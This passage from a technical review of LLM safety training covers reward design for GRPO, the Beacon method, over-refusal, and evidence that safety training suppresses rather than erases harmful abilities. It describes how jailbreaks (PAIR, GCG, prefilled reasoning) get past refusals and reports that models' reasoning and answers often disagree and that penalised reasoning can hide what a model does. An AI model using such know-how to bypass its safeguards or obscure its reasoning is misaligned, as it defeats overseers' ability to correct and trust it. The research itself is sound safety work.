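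Beacon also discards some sampled answers. It pairs the answer with the highest advantage with the one with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, then keeps the three pairs out of four with the largest gaps. This concentrates training on clear contrasts, but it can stop the advantages from cancelling on tokens that all answers share. If one of eight answers is a refusal, the retained advantages add up to about +0.76 instead of zero. If seven are refusals, they add up to about −0.76, which leaves a small net penalty on a shared opening tag.

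For harmless prompts, a reward model scores each answer for safety, usefulness and honesty, and Beacon uses the lower of the safety score and the average of all three. Suppose a needless refusal scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.8 for honesty, while a helpful answer scores 0.9 on all three. Rewarding safety alone would give both answers 0.9, but Beacon gives the refusal 0.6 and the helpful answer 0.9.

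Beacon also adds a KL term on harmless prompts only, which pulls the model towards its behaviour before safety training. This is meant to limit change where the model already behaves well, while leaving it freer to change on harmful prompts. The GRPO objective in these experiments still constrains change on harmful prompts, because it already contains a KL term for all prompts.

The table compares average error rates over the three sets of harmful prompts and XSTest. The "Imitation only" column gives the rates for models trained only to imitate ordinary answers to harmless prompts and the safe responses that Lee and colleagues collected.

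| Model | Before training | GRPO | Imitation only | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.58 | 24.94 | 5.05 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.57 | 15.52 | 4.50 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 43.73 | 24.69 | 29.46 | 16.26 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 39.10 | 16.12 | 19.09 | 6.27 |

Beacon had the lowest average error for every model. Over-refusal stayed between 0.4% and 1.2%, and average reasoning scores rose by 0.3 to 4.6 points after training. For Qwen3-8B, error rates from GPT-6 and human judges were similar to those from Llama-Guard-3, so the result does not depend on one judge.

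For the Qwen3 models, imitation alone accounts for most of the improvement. For the DeepSeek models, combining imitation with GRPO did clearly better than either alone, which is stronger evidence that the two complement each other. However, the eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave harmful answers to more HarmBench prompts after Beacon (20.9%) than after ordinary GRPO (18.8%).

Chen and colleagues also tested three methods from other areas that aim to improve the advantages GRPO calculates, without providing safe examples. None lowered Qwen3-8B's average error below the 15.5% it reached with GRPO, whereas SFT followed by GRPO lowered it to 12.5%. This supports the view that a model needs to see safe answers and restoring a signal to tied groups is not enough.

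Tests with parts of Beacon removed show that the KL term and the combined reward both reduce over-refusal. With only the answer filter and the safe references, Qwen3-8B refused 14.4% of harmless prompts. Adding the KL term reduced this to 7.8%, adding the combined reward to 6.6%, and adding both to 1.2%.

The same tests give weaker evidence on safety. Chen and colleagues credit the safe references with improving safety because adding them to the filter raised the share of safe answers to harmful prompts from 24.3% to 49.7%. But a run with every part except the references reached 50.4%. The reported safety averages are also inconsistent. One run has an average error of 2.36%, but its over-refusal rate of 14.4% alone would add 3.6 points to an average over the four tests.

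### Combining safety with format

A developer who wants safe answers in a particular format can reward the format directly, but the way the two scores combine matters. Let $S$ be 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, and let $F$ be 1 for a well-formed answer and 0 for a malformed one. The reward can multiply the scores or add them, with a weight $w$ on the format:

$$R_{\text{multiply}} = F \times S, \qquad R_{\text{add}} = S + wF$$

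Suppose a model gives four answers to the request about the neighbour's email account. All four comply, but two use the reasoning tags correctly and two leave out the closing tag. Multiplying the format and safety rewards gives every answer a reward of zero, so the group provides no learning signal for GRPO. Adding them with $w=1$ gives rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which become advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in the two well-formed harmful answers then gets a positive advantage, including the instructions for breaking into the account.

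Lowering the format weight does not help in this group. With $w=0.01$, the rewards are 0.01, 0.01, 0 and 0, but dividing by their standard deviation gives the same advantages as before. The weight matters only when the answers also differ in safety.

The positive advantages are less dangerous than they look. All four answers comply, so by the covariance rule from the earlier analysis, the update favours the features that distinguish well-formed answers from malformed ones and does not directly favour compliance in general. It still reinforces the particular wording of two harmful answers, and a scorer that gives any harmful answer a positive advantage is hard to justify in safety training.

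The choice looks different when some answers are refusals. The next table shows the advantages for both groups, with a format weight of 0.1.

| Group | Answer | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful | Well-formed, harmful (two answers) | 0 | +1.00 each |
| All harmful | Malformed, harmful (two answers) | 0 | −1.00 each |
| Mixed | Well-formed refusal | +1.73 | +1.10 |
| Mixed | Malformed refusal | −0.58 | +0.89 |
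| Mixed | Well-formed, harmful (two answers) | −0.58 each | −1.00 each |

In the mixed group, multiplying the scores penalises the malformed refusal as much as the harmful answers. If many refusals are malformed early in training, a reward meant to protect the format could therefore weaken refusal. Adding the scores, with a small weight on format, avoids this because the malformed refusal still gets most of the credit for refusing.

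Multiplying the safety and format rewards also makes advantage collapse more common on difficult prompts. If 2% of a model's answers are safe and half of those are well-formed, only 1% receive a reward. The chance that a group of eight answers includes at least one rewarded answer is then about 8%, compared with 15% if the reward depends on safety alone.

Kim and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues all multiply the rewards despite these drawbacks. Liu and colleagues require the reasoning tags and have a language model check for repetition and gibberish. They say that reinforcement learning sometimes damages formatting or makes a model repeat itself, and that they want to preserve its ability to reason at length. With multiplication, a safe answer that fails these checks gets no reward.

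This strictness prevents the problem seen in the shopping and household tasks, where GRPO reinforced format errors in successful trajectories because the deduction for them was small. Multiplication would have penalised those trajectories. The all-or-nothing reward suits a model that has already learned the format through SFT and seldom produces a malformed refusal. For a model that often gets the format wrong, adding a small format score instead loses fewer useful refusals.

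The model trained with TARS provides some evidence that a multiplied reward can preserve a format. Kim and colleagues put the opening tag in the prompt and checked whether the model wrote the closing one. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a harmful request, 99.9% of the TARS model's responses contained the closing tag, compared with 94.8% for a model trained by imitation. Against GCG, which adds a string of tokens optimised to make the model write a harmful answer where its reasoning should be, the figures were 68.7% and 91.9%. Kim and colleagues did not compare multiplying the format reward with adding it, so the results do not show that multiplication preserved the format.

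A third option is to train the format with a separate loss that acts only on the format tokens:

$$L = L_{\text{safety}} - \mu \sum_{k \in T} \log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

Here $T$ contains the format tokens of well-formed answers and $\mu$ sets the strength of the added term. In the group with four harmful answers, this loss would make the two correctly placed closing tags more likely without directly reinforcing the harmful text between them. Its effect fades as the tags' probabilities approach 1, since the gradient on a token's logit is proportional to $1-p$. The safety reward can still give a malformed refusal full credit.

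The separate loss has to raise the probability of the tags, because shielding them from penalties was not enough to preserve the format in the red-teaming runs. The loss also needs well-formed answers to learn from. If a model has stopped writing the closing tag entirely, $T$ contains no closing tags and the loss cannot restore them. Reference responses like Beacon's could help, since a developer can include the correct tags even when no sampled answer has them.

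## Whether lost behaviour is erased or suppressed

A behaviour that disappears from a model's answers may be erased or only suppressed. If training has erased it, the parameters no longer hold what the model needs to produce it, and the model would have to learn it again from scratch. A suppressed behaviour is one the model can still produce but rarely does. Training can also partly damage an ability without destroying it.

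A response format or refusal that has only been suppressed should be easy to restore, so developers would rather these were suppressed than erased. They want harmful behaviour erased, because an unusual prompt or a little more training might bring it back if it is only suppressed. Most of the evidence concerns unwanted behaviour, and it mainly suggests suppression.

### How to tell the difference

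Sampling alone cannot show whether a behaviour has been erased or suppressed, because softmax gives every token some probability. A model that refuses with probability 0.001 will produce no refusals in 100 answers about 90% of the time. Researchers can calculate the probability of one particular refusal directly, but the model may be more likely to refuse with different wording, so they also use other tests.

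| Test | Sign of suppression | What the result cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The behaviour returns when an instruction asks for it or someone supplies its first words | Whether the prompt revived an old ability or supplied a new one |
| Brief retraining | The behaviour returns in far fewer steps than a model that never had it would need | Without that comparison, whether fast learning only reflects general ability |
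| Probing | A simple classifier can still tell harmful from harmless requests by their hidden embeddings | Whether the model uses that information |
| Intervention | Changing a few weights or activations brings the behaviour back | Whether training had worked through the same weights |

The comparison in the retraining test is essential because SFT pushes hardest on low-probability tokens. In the earlier calculation, it took about 54 penalties of size 1 to lower a tag's probability from 0.98 to 0.5. Under the same assumptions, about eight upward pushes of that size raise it from 0.001 to 0.5. The same rise would occur even in a model that had never learned the tag. Fast relearning is better evidence that an ability survived when the behaviour requires many coordinated choices, such as a plot twist in a story.

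### Toxic language after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what remains in GPT-2 medium, a small, older model, after DPO. They trained the model to prefer its ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences over toxic ones, which they produced by steering the same model. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs of continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

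They then looked for the parts of the network that produce toxic words. Some of a transformer's layers add up thousands of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an activation that depends on the text so far:

$$\mathrm{output}(h) = \sum_i g(\langle k_i, h\rangle)\, v_i$$

Here $h$ is the embedding entering the layer, and $g$ is a function that is close to zero for most negative inputs and close to its input for large positive ones. The key vector $k_i$ determines when the value vector $v_i$ contributes. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then searched for value vectors that pointed in a similar direction to the probe. Many of these vectors promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's embedding reduced the original model's toxicity score to 0.305, so the vector's direction affects the output and is not just correlated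 with toxicity.

DPO hardly changed these vectors. Each parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before DPO, where 1 means the same direction. But small changes across many earlier layers had shifted the embeddings, so the toxic vectors received lower activations. When the researchers multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic vectors by ten, the toxicity score rose back to 0.458. The model still predicted ordinary text about as well.

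This is strong evidence that the ability to write toxic text survived, but weaker evidence about how DPO had reduced toxicity. Multiplying a key vector by ten multiplies its inner product with the embedding by ten, without changing the sign. If DPO had lowered that product from 2 to 0.3, the scaling would raise it to 3, above its value before training. The intervention may therefore have added a new push towards toxicity instead of undoing what DPO did. Scaling the same vectors in the original model would help to distinguish these explanations.

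*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested the explanation more directly on several models. The researchers took each model before DPO, selected the 256 value vectors most similar to a toxicity probe, and set only those vectors' activations to their post-DPO levels. This reproduced 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, depending on the model, so most of DPO's effect must involve other parts of the network. The result changes the account of how DPO suppresses toxicity, but it is not evidence that DPO erased the toxic vectors.

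### Fine-tuning as a thin layer over existing abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they had created themselves. In one experiment, they trained a model to count how often certain letters occur in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter "b", using strings that contained exactly one more "b" than "a". The model could succeed by counting "a" as before and adding one. They call such a small addition to an existing ability a wrapper.

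After this training, the model did badly at its original task of counting "a"s. But removing 5 to 15 neurons largely restored this ability when the fine-tuning had used a small learning rate, and a probe could still recover the number of "a"s from the embeddings. Retraining restored perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps, while a model that had previously learned to count only "b"s needed about 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate.

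Jain and colleagues also found signs that fine-tuning can damage the old ability itself. When the learning rate was larger and the model had little earlier practice at counting "b", the probe recovered the number of "a"s less accurately. Whether fine-tuning leaves an old ability intact therefore depends on the size of the updates and on what the model had learned before.

They repeated the retraining test on models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. The control was a model that had never seen stories with twists. The table shows the share of stories with a twist. It covers the fine-tuning method whose models began retraining with the same share as the control.

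| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, first learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, second learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never learned twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The models that had once written twists relearned them sooner, which general ability alone would not explain. However, the percentages are imprecise. All but one of those reported for this test match a whole number of stories out of 16, which suggests that each is based on only 16 stories. If so, the first gap, after 30 steps, is nine stories against five. The training loss is stronger evidence, because in the models that had once written twists it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

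Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) later applied the same idea to safety in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*. They created artificial requests that combined a task with an object, since a task such as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but harmful with "bomb". They then trained small models to refuse harmful combinations using SFT, DPO or unlearning. Unlearning explicitly lowers the probability of harmful responses. Where possible, they repeated the analysis on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B with 500 safe and unsafe instructions.

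If safety training changes a weight matrix from $W$ to $W+\Delta W$, its output for an input $a$ becomes

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa + \Delta W a$$

Any change can be written in this way, but here the second term was close to zero for harmless requests and much larger for harmful ones. It also pointed mostly in directions that the original matrix hardly produced, so the activations for harmful and harmless requests formed separate clusters. Adding more than the full $\Delta W$ made models trained with SFT more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) without making them worse on harmless requests. This intervention shows that the change affects refusals, which the clusters alone could not show.

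Successful jailbreaks produced activations like those of harmless requests, so the added term barely responded to them and the model answered using its old abilities. One type succeeded 97.2% of the time against a small model trained with DPO, so the harmful ability had clearly survived. However, the small models refused by writing a single special token, which is much simpler than a real assistant's refusal. If refusal in larger models also depends on such a small change, another small change could remove it while leaving most of the network as it was.

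### Why safety training changes the first few tokens most

Refusal may also depend mainly on how a response begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and safety-trained versions of Gemma and Llama-2 and found that safety training mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. Even the base models tend to continue a response that begins as a refusal, and the safety-trained models may continue one that begins by complying. Safety training therefore leaves the ability to write the rest of a harmful answer largely intact.

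*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explained this by the tendency of language models to continue a text in the way it began. The base model may give a low probability to a refusal opening such as "I can't help with that" after a harmful request, but once the opening is there, the words that follow are easy to predict. Training has little effect on tokens that are already nearly certain, for the same reason that a single penalty hardly affects a well-learned tag.

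They prove a version of this for SFT and DPO. If the base model gives every later token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, the gradient of its next-token probabilities at those positions satisfies

$$\lVert \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\rVert < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the bound is $0.2C$. The later probabilities then stay close to those of the base model throughout training. The proof requires the updates to become smaller as their number grows, so it covers only a limited total amount of training.

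Real models meet the assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. At that value, the bound is too loose to rule anything out, because the push on a token's own logit would still be half its maximum, and a response has many more later tokens than opening ones. The measurements support the claim that training tends to change the opening more than the rest, but not the claim that it leaves the rest almost unchanged.

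*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also suggests that training need not be shallow. The researchers trained three models with DPO in stages and measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of 200 unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, the average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO, so both methods had an effect well beyond the opening. But the measure covers only the rejected responses. DPO can also make unrelated text less likely, as it did in the Pythia-410M experiments, so some of the deeper suppression may not be specific to harmful content. Even a large fall in probability does not show that the model has lost the ability to produce the text.

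A model can also still detect harm deep into a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the chat template's marker for the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of a response. The hidden embeddings at this marker clearly separated harmful from harmless text, and the separation grew as the response went on. The embeddings of the ordinary tokens just before the marker separated them much less clearly. This fits the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that refusals can come to depend on the chat template. A model may therefore continue a harmful answer even when it has the information it needs to stop.

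### Safe answers after unsafe reasoning

Suppression is easier to see in models that reason before they answer, because unwanted content can disappear from the answer but still appear in the reasoning. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how often the reasoning and the answer disagree. They call this mismatch "deceptive safety alignment", although they measured inconsistency, not intent to deceive.

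A language model judged each sentence of the reasoning separately. A sentence counted as showing awareness if it identified the harm in a request and gave this as a reason to refuse or change course. A second model judged the safety of the reasoning as a whole and of the final answer. The researchers counted the reasoning as safe if it contained at least one sentence showing awareness or if the second model judged it safe overall. They recorded a mismatch when only the reasoning or only the answer was safe.

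The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that led to a mismatch. "Attacked" means someone other than the model wrote the beginning of its reasoning to steer it towards complying.

| Model | StrongREJECT | StrongREJECT, attacked | SafeChain | SafeChain, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 5.8 | 37.4 | 20.8 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek 8B, based on Llama 3 | 23.6 | 28.8 | 22.4 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek 8B, based on Qwen3 | 2.6 | 33.2 | 15.0 | 34.4 |
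| DeepSeek 14B, based on Qwen2 | 26.2 | 25.6 | 20.2 | 22.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.0 | 1.6 | 5.8 | 10.8 |

Mismatches between reasoning and answer were common in most of the models and usually became more common under attack. The mismatch rates include both unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer and safe reasoning followed by a harmful one. Sometimes the second kind can account for only a small part of the rate because few answers were unsafe. When attacked on StrongREJECT, Gemma4-8B had a mismatch rate of 37.4% but gave unsafe answers to only 2.6% of prompts, so at least 34.8 percentage points must come from unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer.

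The researchers also checked the automatic labels on 100 ordinary responses from the 14-billion-parameter model. The majority view of three human judges matched the automatic label for 92 of them. According to the automatic labels, 13 responses had unsafe reasoning but a safe answer, and five had safe reasoning but an unsafe answer. With only 18 such mismatches, the split between the two kinds is only a rough guide.

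To look for a cause, Zhou and colleagues compared the hidden embeddings of harmful and harmless prompts just before the reasoning and just before the answer. In a two-dimensional projection, the centres of the two groups were much further apart before the answer, with the distance rising from 8.5 to 59.1 in the 14-billion-parameter model. They suggest that training only on the safety of the final answer concentrates the model's recognition of harm there. But the distance grew similarly in GPT-oss-20B, from 15.2 to 64.1, even though that model had few mismatches, so the growth alone does not explain the inconsistency. The researchers also made the models skip the reasoning when collecting the embeddings before the answer, so these embeddings do not show what happens after unsafe reasoning.

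Their remedy, SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), adds a reward for the reasoning. For harmful prompts, the reward is

$$R = \tfrac12 R_{\text{reasoning}}\left(1-\frac{k}{N}\right) + \tfrac12 R_{\text{answer}}$$

where $N$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning and $k$ is the number that come before the model first recognises the harm and acts on it. If it never does, $k$ equals $N$ and the first term is zero. Suppose a model recognises the harm after five of 20 sentences, its reasoning scores 0.8 for safety and its answer scores 1. The reward is $\tfrac12 \times 0.8 \times 0.75 + \tfrac12 = 0.8$. The same answer after reasoning that never recognises the harm earns only 0.5.

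Training used DAPO, the variant of GRPO introduced earlier, on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. Half of the training examples began with misleading reasoning that the model had to overcome. The next table compares rewards for the DeepSeek model based on Qwen3, again showing the percentage of mismatches.

| Reward for harmful prompts | StrongREJECT, attacked | SafeChain |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.2 | 15.0 |
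| Safe answer only | 29.1 | 3.7 |
| Safe reasoning only | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| Early recognition of harm only | 18.5 | 8.2 |
| Combined reward (SARA) | 14.7 | 3.6 |

Under attack, rewarding the reasoning led to half as many mismatches as rewarding the answer alone. Without an attack, the answer reward did just as well, which counts against the idea that rewarding only the answer generally causes unsafe reasoning to persist. The 14-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. Under attack, its mismatch rate was 15.3% with SARA and 19.5% with the answer reward. Without an attack, the rate was slightly higher with SARA (5.4% against 4.2%).

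The combined reward also made the Qwen3-based model's final answers slightly less safe under attack, with 97.4% safe compared with 99.4% when only the answer earned a reward. Part of the improvement in reasoning could come from the model learning to satisfy the sentence judge, which the researchers used in both training and evaluation. However, two judges not used in training also found more awareness of harm in SARA's reasoning under attack.

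A model whose reasoning looks safe may still have the harmful ability. Work that Zhou and colleagues cite suggests that penalising reasoning traces can make them less informative about what a model is doing.

### Lost formats and refusals

None of these studies examined a response format that disappeared during reinforcement learning, but two of the training runs described earlier hint at suppression. In the video experiment, a tag from the model's earlier training came back after SFT had taught it a different tag. The collapsing search agent issued a valid search again after an error message explained the tags. This second case is weaker evidence because the message may have supplied the format as well as reminded the model of it.

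For refusals, the closest evidence comes from deliberate removal. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Different Paths to Harmful Compliance*, found that reward-based fine-tuning left internal safety representations largely intact. It is less clear whether refusals were erased or suppressed in the models that lost them accidentally under DPO, since either would lower the refusal rate. If those models mainly lost the opening tokens of a refusal, they should still complete one when given its first words.

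Retraining could provide more evidence about whether a lost behaviour was erased or suppressed. Researchers could briefly train a model that has lost its refusals or format on examples of the missing behaviour. They could then train a similar model that never learned the behaviour on the same examples and compare how quickly each improves. For a format, the test should require several tags in the right places, since almost any model can quickly learn to write one opening tag. For refusals, the test should also include harmless requests, because a model that quickly learns to refuse everything has not recovered its ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.
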